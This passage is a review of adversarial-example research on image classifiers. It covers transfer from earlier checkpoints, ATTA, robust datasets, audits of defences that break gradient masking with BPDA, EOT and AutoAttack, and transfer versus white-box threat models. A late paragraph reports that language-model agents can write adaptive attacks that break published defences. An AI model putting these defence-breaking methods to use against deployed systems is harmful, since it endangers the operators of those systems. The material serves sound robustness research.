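Zheng, Zhang and colleagues compared six surrogates for an adversarially trained model. Three were the same model one, two and three epochs earlier, and three were trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. They computed adversarial examples on each surrogate, then calculated ratios comparing the errors and the loss these examples caused on the surrogate and on the target. For the earlier versions of the target, both ratios were above 0.93 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the examples transferred better than those from the separately trained models.

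A simple approximation explains why. If training moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ, the loss on a stored example becomes

$$L(\theta+\Delta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) + \Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

After one epoch Δ is usually small, so the example keeps most of its strength. The two versions of the model also share any quirks that come from their common starting point and training history. A model trained from another seed shares with them only what both learn from the data, so attacks that exploit such quirks don't transfer to it, as Crawford and colleagues found.

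But training on a stored example lowers its loss, which makes the second term negative, so the example weakens faster than the small size of Δ would suggest. This may be why epoch-old examples transferred well for Zheng and colleagues, whose model had trained on fresh examples, while a much shorter delay ruined the network of Bhat and colleagues, which had trained only on old ones. Good transfer to a robust model therefore does not show that training on old examples is enough to make a model robust.

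### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Zheng and colleagues built a training method on this finding, ATTA, which updates old perturbations instead of reusing them unchanged. It saves the altered version of each image, and the next epoch's attack starts from that version and takes one or more gradient steps on the current weights. With one step per epoch, a perturbation contains ten steps after ten epochs, each computed on a different version of the model. In a test on saved CIFAR-10 models, one step on each of ten successive versions raised the final model's loss as much as twelve ordinary PGD steps on that model alone.

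ATTA takes two steps to keep old perturbations useful. Training usually crops and flips each image at random, which would put a saved perturbation in the wrong place, so ATTA records each transformation and reverses it before saving the perturbation. Without this step, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. ATTA also discards all perturbations every ten epochs, because the model's weights change so much early in training that the first perturbations are little use later.

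The results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. All attacks use the finished model's own gradients.

| Start of each attack | Steps per epoch | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1 | 93.18% | 22.30% | 21.63% | 435 min |
| Original image | 10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 46.77% | 2,027 min |
| Saved perturbation | 1 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 48.18% | 134 min |
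| Saved perturbation | 10 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 52.60% | 690 min |

Carrying perturbations over from one epoch to the next more than doubled the robust accuracy of training with one attack step per epoch. It also beat ordinary ten-step training, by 3.9 points under the 20-step attack but only 1.4 under the longer one. The training schedules seem to have differed, however. Both one-step methods do about the same work per epoch, yet one took more than three times as long, so it probably ran for more epochs. Zheng and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but the one-step ATTA model kept 48.48% accuracy under PGD with 20 random restarts, so most of its robustness is probably real.

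*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* applies a related idea to one-step training. It starts FGSM from an adversarial perturbation instead of random noise to improve the training examples.

ATTA's results can't show how old an example may be, because every example it trains on includes at least one step on the current weights. Gray-box training changes the age, variety and number of the examples at once. Of the three papers, only the one by Bhat and colleagues isolates age, and only on MNIST, with one architecture and one random seed. None of the three repeats the fixed-delay test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

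### Datasets meant to make ordinary training robust

The most extreme alternative to fresh examples is a dataset meant to make a model robust through ordinary training. Models trained on either of two such datasets resisted PGD but failed under AutoAttack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built the first in 2019. If it had worked, it would have been strong evidence that training examples don't need to be updated at all as the model changes.

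To make each image, they used a network that was already adversarially trained. They took an original image x, started from an unrelated image x_r, and changed x_r by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert g(x) - g(x_r)\rVert_2$$

where g is the output of the network's last layer before classification. The finished image keeps the label of x. It should contain the patterns that the robust network uses to recognise x, but not the fragile ones that this network ignores.

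Tsilivis, Su and Kempe optimised a dataset for robustness more directly in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*. They replaced the neural network with kernel regression, which can approximate a very wide network and has an exact formula for its trained predictions. Over many rounds, they attacked those predictions with PGD and adjusted the training images and labels to reduce the resulting loss. They also rebuilt the dataset of Ilyas and colleagues and trained the same small convolutional network on each dataset. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

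| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the kernel-optimised dataset | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, on the rebuilt Ilyas dataset | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| Fresh adversarial training, on the original images | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Under PGD, a network trained on the kernel-optimised dataset appears more than twice as robust as an adversarially trained one. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 0%, and halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 raises it only to 0.02%. The version of the dataset published earlier by Ilyas and colleagues failed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 60.73% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack.

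The cause was extreme confidence. For cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the correct class's score z_y is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class. As p_y approaches 1, this slope approaches zero, and so does the gradient that PGD needs. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the gradients shrink on correctly classified test images as training continued, while the loss on misclassified images grew. Adversarial training lowered the loss on both groups. Robust accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero, which suggests that the network gained confidence at that point and not robustness. A gradient attack that maximised a different loss reduced accuracy to 0.00% on both datasets, so the gradients could still lead to adversarial examples when the attack did not depend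 on cross-entropy.

A ResNet-20 trained on the same kernel-optimised dataset had 81.53% clean accuracy, but ordinary PGD reduced it to 0.20%. The small network was not robust either, but masking prevented PGD from revealing its coverage gap.

### Robust dataset distillation

Later work combines this goal with dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation (2025)* calls adversarial robustness a relatively underexplored part of the field. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization (2024)* introduces an early method that penalises curvature in the loss, based on a theoretical result that curvature bounds the adversarial loss.

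In *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025) criticise that work for testing only against relatively weak attacks. Their method adversarially trains a network on the full dataset and records its weights along the way. It then adjusts the synthetic images until ordinary training on them moves a network's weights along the same path. This failed at first because adversarial training changes the weights too abruptly for training on a small dataset to reproduce. They therefore recorded a running average of the weights instead, which raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 4.80% to 11.85% with ten images per class on CIFAR-10.

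With 50 images per class, their method reached 62.86% clean accuracy and 10.72% under the same attack, while the distillation methods they compared it with, none built for robustness, scored between 1.99% and 4.27%. With one image per class, its accuracy was 14.33% under PGD and 12.21% under AutoAttack. The small difference between these two scores is a good sign that masking does not explain most of the gain, though the gain is small.

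In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) attack the synthetic images during distillation and concentrate on those closest to being misclassified. The next table compares their dataset with one from D4M, a method not designed for robustness, on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 64.73% | 22.49% | 3.56% |
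| D4M | 69.81% | 21.77% | 3.50% |

Training on the robust dataset gives accuracy four points higher under PGD at 2/255 (27.04% against 23.08%), but almost no advantage under AutoAttack, and it lowers clean accuracy by five points. At 8/255, the model of Li and colleagues has 2.58% accuracy under PGD and 0.10% under VMI-FGSM, another iterative attack.

The small network with fresh adversarial training kept 26.18% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, but it was trained on all of CIFAR-10, not 500 synthetic images. Fresh adversarial training on the same 500 images would show how much of the difference comes from compression and how much from leaving out the attack.

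## Audits of published defences, and how to tell the two errors apart

A fixed example set and a failed gradient attack can both make a weak defence look strong. Audits of published defences have mostly found failed gradient attacks, because designers who claim white-box robustness usually report the result of a gradient attack.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradients that did not lead to the model's adversarial examples, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The audit left out ensemble adversarial training, whose designers claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see the weights.

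The other two defences were adversarial training on fresh PGD examples, which kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and cascade training, whose designers had already reported low accuracy.

The next table gives results for four of the seven. PixelDefend and thermometer encoding used CIFAR-10, and the other two used ImageNet. The budget was about 8/255 except for the input transformations, where the limit was on the total change to the image.

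| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, with training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
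| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards nearby ones with a high probability under a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest one that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds the closest output only approximately, which disrupted many of the examples. The best attack left the defence with 55% accuracy.

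### How a design breaks gradients

The audit describes three faults. Gradients are "shattered" when a component has no useful slope, such as a step that rounds pixel values. The remedy is to run the real component forwards but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If g is a cleaning step that barely changes the image, the substitute can be a function that changes nothing at all:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

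Here f is the classifier and x̂ is the current altered image. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps.

"Stochastic" gradients come from defences that change the image or network at random on every run. A gradient from one run may be little use on the next. The attacker can average over many random draws t₁ to tₙ, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

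$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

One defence randomly switched off neurons and had been tested with a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random resizing was published with the claim that an attack over many random patterns was computationally impossible, but such an attack was later carried out using expectation over transformation (EOT).

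Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the passes, so a hundred passes that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. BPDA can bypass the loop, as it did for PixelDefend. An attacker can also search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

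Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. When masking is learned, as in the degenerate minimum of one-step adversarial training, the attacker can compute the gradient correctly, but it points in the wrong direction. The attacker has no faulty component to replace and has to change the starting point, the loss or the whole attack method.

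#### Both errors in one model

Thermometer encoding writes a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. Its designers built a special gradient attack for this encoding and used it for both training and testing. The adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under that attack. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy to 67%, so the 80% figure overstated its white-box robustness.

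BPDA then replaced each digit's sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp and reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50% at the same perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues attributed the difference to training on the special attack, which was too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one. Gradient masking had therefore hidden a coverage gap. The transfer test revealed the masking but still overestimated accuracy by 37 points.

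### Thirteen more defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one-third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

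"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke all thirteen defences it examined. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so this result is not an estimate of how often defences fail. But they were not chosen for being easy to break, and breaking them took no new techniques. Their designers had often reused an adaptive attack made for an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and usually close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

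Tramèr and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because they used the wrong loss. Raising that loss did not reliably bring the model closer to an error, so even a perfect search for its maximum could miss an adversarial example. This differs from gradient masking because better gradients would not help. Similarly, in the earlier ten-class example, the change with the highest cross-entropy left the model's answer correct.

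Several of the thirteen papers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Many such combinations turned out less robust than adversarial training alone because, as with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had failed to find the adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

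### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is odd because the attacker with more options has done worse.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one | An iterative attack can refine its first step |
| A transfer or gradient-free attack does more damage than a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can use those attacks too |
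| Some accuracy remains when the budget is unlimited | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Gradients should guide a search better than chance |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | It allows every change that the smaller budget allows |

The earlier one-dimensional example shows the fourth sign, since FGSM finds no adversarial example even though almost one in five random changes within the budget is adversarial. The comparison network for cascade training showed the fifth sign when its accuracy under FGSM rose with the budget.

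Any of these signs is good evidence that an attack has underperformed, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it has worked. Although Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, researchers began to use it as a test that a defence could pass.

#### A noisy defence that passes

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns how much to add during adversarial training. According to the paper that introduced it, the defence shows none of the five signs.

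Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, with and without the noise. Under ten-step PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 noise draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noisy network was less robust than the plain one. This reversal under PGD occurred with every version of the noise they tried.

The checklist probably fails to detect the noise because the noise weakens gradient attacks without stopping them. Iterative attacks still do more damage than one-step attacks, and larger budgets still lower accuracy, so the measured accuracies fall in the expected order even though each is too high. The comparison with a noise-free network under averaged gradients reveals the error. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but say this would still miss some cases.

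#### Label smoothing

A defence does not need randomness to pass. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) study label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct class a probability below 100% and share the rest among the other classes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step examples with a large random start. Increasing the smoothing alone raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. With ten-step adversarial training, the gradient masking largely disappeared.

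The proposed explanation is that smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images, while adversarial examples remain a little further away. The mathematical argument for this is only a sketch, but the experiment isolates the effect well.

Feature scattering, a published defence that uses label smoothing and generally passes the five tests, kept 42.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 100-step PGD at 8/255. An attack that Naseer and colleagues designed to detect masking reduced this to 1.1%. The attack still computes gradients through the defended model, but its loss also rewards changes that bring the model's outputs closer to those of a surrogate with useful gradients. Unlike a transfer attack, it uses the surrogate only to guide the search, and every step also takes account of the defended model.

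#### Masking as a matter of degree

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* suggests a sixth sign: a large fall in accuracy from a one-step attack to a stronger one. It tests a CIFAR-10 network trained by clipping the gradients used to update its weights. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network had 54.0% accuracy under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD and 41.0% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD to 4.0%, and removing the limit lowered it to zero. Four of the five original signs were therefore absent (the paper gives no result for the fifth, random search), yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0%.

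The sixth sign can also appear in a network with no defence. In the same table, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 falls from 43.0% under FGSM to 0% under PGD. A large fall shows that one gradient step is a poor test of the network, but it doesn't show whether a stronger attack would also fail. The figures come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used only about 200 images.

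### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning for each model. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them.

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that maximises cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a loss based on differences between the model's raw class scores, called logits.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error.
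- Square is the gradient-free attack that also exposed PubDef's weakness.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits overall. Doubling all of a model's logits makes it more confident but leaves its answers and this loss unchanged. Cross-entropy changes, and its gradient can shrink almost to zero when the model is very confident.

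AutoAttack includes Square, which uses no gradients, because its three gradient attacks could all fail for the same reason. Square is usually weaker than gradient attacks. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 47.84% accuracy under Square and 38.99% under APGD-DLR at 8/255. If Square lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack has probably failed.

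Feature scattering on CIFAR-100 shows why the mixture of attacks helps. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, its accuracy was 44.8% under the cross-entropy attack, 24.7% under Square, 8.3% under FAB and 3.0% under the DLR attack. Changing the loss, without using a surrogate model, therefore accounts for most of the drop in accuracy.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources on robustness testing, summarises AutoAttack's first large trial, which re-tested more than 50 defended models. Accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks, and designers can produce a model that happens to resist all of them. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defences.

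### Comparing transfer and white-box results

Running both a transfer attack and a white-box attack gives four possible outcomes. "High" here means well above the accuracy of an undefended model under the same attack.

| | High accuracy under white-box attack | Low accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| **High accuracy under transfer attack** | Possibly robust; try gradient-free and adaptive attacks | Coverage gap |
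| **Low accuracy under transfer attack** | Gradient masking | No robustness |

PubDef belongs in the top right cell, with 88.6% accuracy under the worst transfer attack and 0% under white-box PGD.

#### SOAR and the opposite error

An early version of SOAR belongs in the bottom left cell. Ma and colleagues wanted to replace adversarial training with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to small changes. They approximated the loss near each image by its slope and curvature:

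$$L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\nabla^2 L(x)\,\delta$$

The method bounds the largest value this expression can take within the budget and adds the bound to the training loss. Its first version measured slope and curvature at the original image.

A two-class linear model shows what can go wrong. Let f be the probability it assigns to class 1, y the correct label (0 or 1) and w its weights. Then

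$$\nabla L = (f-y)\,w, \qquad \nabla^2 L = f(1-f)\,ww^{\top}$$

If y = 1 and f = 0.9999, both multipliers are about 0.0001 in size. The model can therefore nearly eliminate the penalty by becoming very confident, without reducing the weights that an attacker exploits. The same happened in the full network, where the average probability of the predicted class reached 99.99%, compared with 70.33% for an adversarially trained network.

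Later versions measured the penalty from a different starting point. Using a random point did not help, but using a point reached by one adversarial step, where the model is less confident, helped considerably. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The transferred examples come from a separately trained, undefended network.

| Training | Clean | White-box PGD, 20 steps | Transferred PGD, 20 steps |
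|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR, original image | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| SOAR, random point | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| SOAR, one adversarial step | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |
| Fresh adversarial training | 80.64% | 42.86% | 77.19% |

In the first row, the transferred examples show that accuracy under the best white-box attack is at most 2.86%, although white-box PGD made the defence look almost perfect. Here the transfer test reveals an error that white-box PGD misses, the reverse of what happened with PubDef.

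#### When both results are high

The last two rows of the table both belong in the top left cell, and SOAR has the better score in every column. Stronger tests reverse the order:

| Attack at 8/255 | SOAR, one adversarial step | Fresh adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA (gradient-free) | 68.57% | 47.27% |
| Square (gradient-free) | 35.94% | 47.84% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 53.40% | 41.57% |
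| APGD, DLR loss, aimed at chosen wrong classes | 18.25% | 38.99% |

SOAR's apparent advantage holds under SimBA, another attack that uses only the model's outputs, but not under Square. One gradient-free attack is therefore not enough to rule out masking, because it may be too weak.

Ma and colleagues suggest three explanations: SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, it may partly mask its gradients, or its approximation may be too inaccurate at large budgets. They point out that masking cannot explain all the robustness, because the gradient-free attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. That is fair, but SOAR's accuracy of 18.25% is less than half that of ordinary adversarial training.

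The high transfer scores in this cell are also weak evidence, because the examples were made with an undefended network, and such examples barely reduce a robust network's accuracy.

The diagnosis of a defence can change when the attack improves. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training first had 67% accuracy under transfer and 80% under the designers' white-box attack. The white-box attack was the weaker of the two, which indicates masking. With BPDA, white-box accuracy fell to 30% while transfer accuracy remained 67%, which indicates a coverage gap. It is therefore safer to check for masking before measuring the gap.

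### Recent cases

#### Gradients that round to zero

Masking can occur in models with no defence at all. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They attacked a ResNet-20 using APGD with two different losses:

| Budget | Accuracy, cross-entropy loss | Accuracy, logit-difference loss |
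|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

When the attack uses cross-entropy, accuracy rises as the attacker's budget grows, and stays high even when the attacker can set every pixel to any value. Another ResNet-20, trained on a simpler set of ballots, had 100% accuracy at a budget of 255/255 under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the other attack.

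The cause is the limited precision of computer arithmetic. For one image, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. Converting them to probabilities gives the second class about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the vector of correct answers:

$$(1,\,0) - (1,\,0) = (0,\,0)$$

Every earlier layer multiplies this zero by its own slopes, so the gradient at the image is also zero and PGD does not move the image. The kernel-optimised datasets in the previous section caused a similar problem, but there the gradients became very small rather than zero. A random start may not help, because the gradient can be zero at later steps too.

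The logit difference has a slope of 1 or −1 with respect to each logit, however confident the model is. Mahmood and colleagues had to adapt the DLR loss because its standard formula uses the third-largest logit, and a ballot bubble has only two classes. They removed the denominator, which left the logit difference.

#### TRADES and diffusion purifiers

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered images. According to Talluri, Li and others showed in 2025 that it can mask gradients with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. It does not always mask them. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES and no label smoothing had 56.4% accuracy under PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a modest difference. A good result for one TRADES model therefore does not show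 that one trained with different settings is free of masking.

Diffusion purifiers add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. They combine a long computation with randomness, two of the faults identified in the 2018 audit. Talluri describes work, also from 2025, in which Kassis and others found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through this process incorrectly and sampled too few random runs. Once they corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. Talluri suggests testing with at least 50 random draws.

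#### A purifier that may not mask

Some cleaning steps withstand attacks better. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Some compression models aim only to match the original pixels closely, while others also fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree. They attacked these defences using gradients through the whole defence, BPDA with no substitute for the compression step, and BPDA with a network trained to imitate that step. For models with adjustable realism, they also used gradients from a different realism setting.

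With one adjustable model, a ResNet-50 had 8.60% accuracy on ImageNet at low realism and 21.18% at high realism, under the most effective 8/255 attack on each setting. Räber and colleagues argue that masking does not explain the difference. They tested a range of attacks, which makes this more credible than a single PGD result would, but they used ten PGD steps by default, whereas the 2018 audit used 100 to 10,000. The high-realism accuracy may fall further with a longer search.

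#### Automatic tests

Several recent tools try to detect masking before a compute-intensive attack is run. Talluri presents one that checks, among other things, whether an attack has reached a point where it can no longer increase the loss. In trials on CIFAR-10 models, 92% of the cases it flagged did have masked gradients. This figure measures how often a warning is right, but not how many masked models the tool misses, which matters more to someone about to trust a defence.

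Language-model agents may eventually write adaptive attacks. Talluri summarises a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which one agent broke 75% of defences rewritten as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in their original research code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Talluri attributes the gap to practical problems such as complex libraries and incompatible software versions. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably out of date, and the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks may not last.

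## Competitions and hidden weights: when attackers can only transfer

The audits of 2018 and 2020 gave the attacker the model's weights. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and return only the model's answers, so an outsider has to query the model or transfer examples made with another one. Some researchers conclude that a defence against transfer attacks is worth having even if a white-box attack reduces the model's accuracy to 0%.

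### The case for defending against weaker attackers

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box attacker unrealistic. They would rely on secret weights and query monitoring to stop stronger attackers, leaving training to handle only transfer attacks from public models. Training against white-box attacks as well lowers clean accuracy. On their three datasets, the best models trained on fresh adversarial examples scored 11 to 17 points below undefended models on clean inputs. Some attackers also get very few tries, because a failed attempt in malware detection or authentication can expose them.

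In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

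Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, so a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge still has value. They add that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many queries.

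This evidence is suggestive, but the 9,000 pages were those on which the detector was uncertain, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. An incident report may also omit how an attacker found the input that worked. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

Other work supports a milder version of the claim. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. All the assumptions held somewhere in practice, but research often gave attackers information they rarely have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see the weights of such a system or easily query it.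 They also cannot change its input features freely, because the features constrain one another. The paper argues that blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, are a more practical threat, and that most defences against gradient attacks bring too little benefit for the resources they need.

### Stolen weights, private surrogates and the white-box bound

Hiding a model's weights may not protect it. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that if a company ships its model to users, attackers can reverse-engineer the weights, and they cite a 2016 case study of Google's phishing-page filter. They also concede that a well-funded attacker can collect data, pay people to label it or let the target model do so, and train a surrogate that the defender has never seen. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that labels from the target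 are especially useful because the attacker can choose inputs that trace the target's decision boundary, so the surrogate learns the target's particular mistakes as well as the task.

An attacker may also find a coverage gap without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could adapt a gradient attack by picking changes at random and keeping the best ones. The Square attack, which also searches at random, defeated PubDef this way.

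The strongest argument for white-box testing is that it also covers weaker attackers, because a white-box attacker could choose any example that a transfer attack is allowed to use. If a model would keep 50% accuracy against the best possible white-box attack, no transfer or query attack within the same budget can push it below 50%, even one not yet invented. A transfer test provides no such lower bound. However, researchers can only estimate accuracy under the best white-box attack, and gradient masking can make their estimate too high. The bound is also useless if it is close to zero, as it was for nearly every ImageNet model in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues accordingly called white-box security the stronger and ideal goal, but considered security against attackers without the weights more tractable for deployed models.

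The choice between the two goals depends on how common strong attacks are and how much damage they do. On clean CIFAR-10 images, PubDef is 10.8 points more accurate than the model with fresh training, but it is 58.5 points less accurate under the 1,000-query Square attack. Let q be the share of inputs that come from such an attacker, and let an error on one of them cost c times as much as an error on a clean input. The two models do equally well when

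$$10.8\,(1-q) = 58.5\,c\,q$$

If all errors are equally harmful, PubDef is the better choice when fewer than about 16% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as other errors, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. The first threshold may suit a photo-sorting service, while the second is closer to what a malware filter needs. Adding random noise to the inputs, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, would raise both thresholds but would not protect the model if its weights leak.

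### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, to test defences against independent attackers. Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers, argued that researchers cannot establish robustness with attacks they prepared in advance, because a new attack may work in a way they did not expect. Teams therefore submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on ImageNet-like photographs. Attack programs received the images and a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255, but could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

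Tramèr and colleagues entered their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, which finished first of 70 defences in the first development round. Its accuracy under attack averaged 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were deliberately easy, and the model's clean accuracy on them was 97.9%, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points.

The team then released the model, and many competitors built on it. The final round, in October 2017, had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong answer and 65 that aimed for a particular one. These are the results for four of the defences:

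| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Released model with random resizing and padding (team iyswim) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Released model with random changes to the image (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The released model fell from first place to 56th, although its weights had not changed. Once the weights were public, anyone could compute gradients on the model, and the winning attack did. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) lists that attack's eight surrogates, which included the released model and two other ensemble-trained networks. The final round was therefore partly a white-box test for this model, and its 1.9% result shows the effect of making secret weights public.

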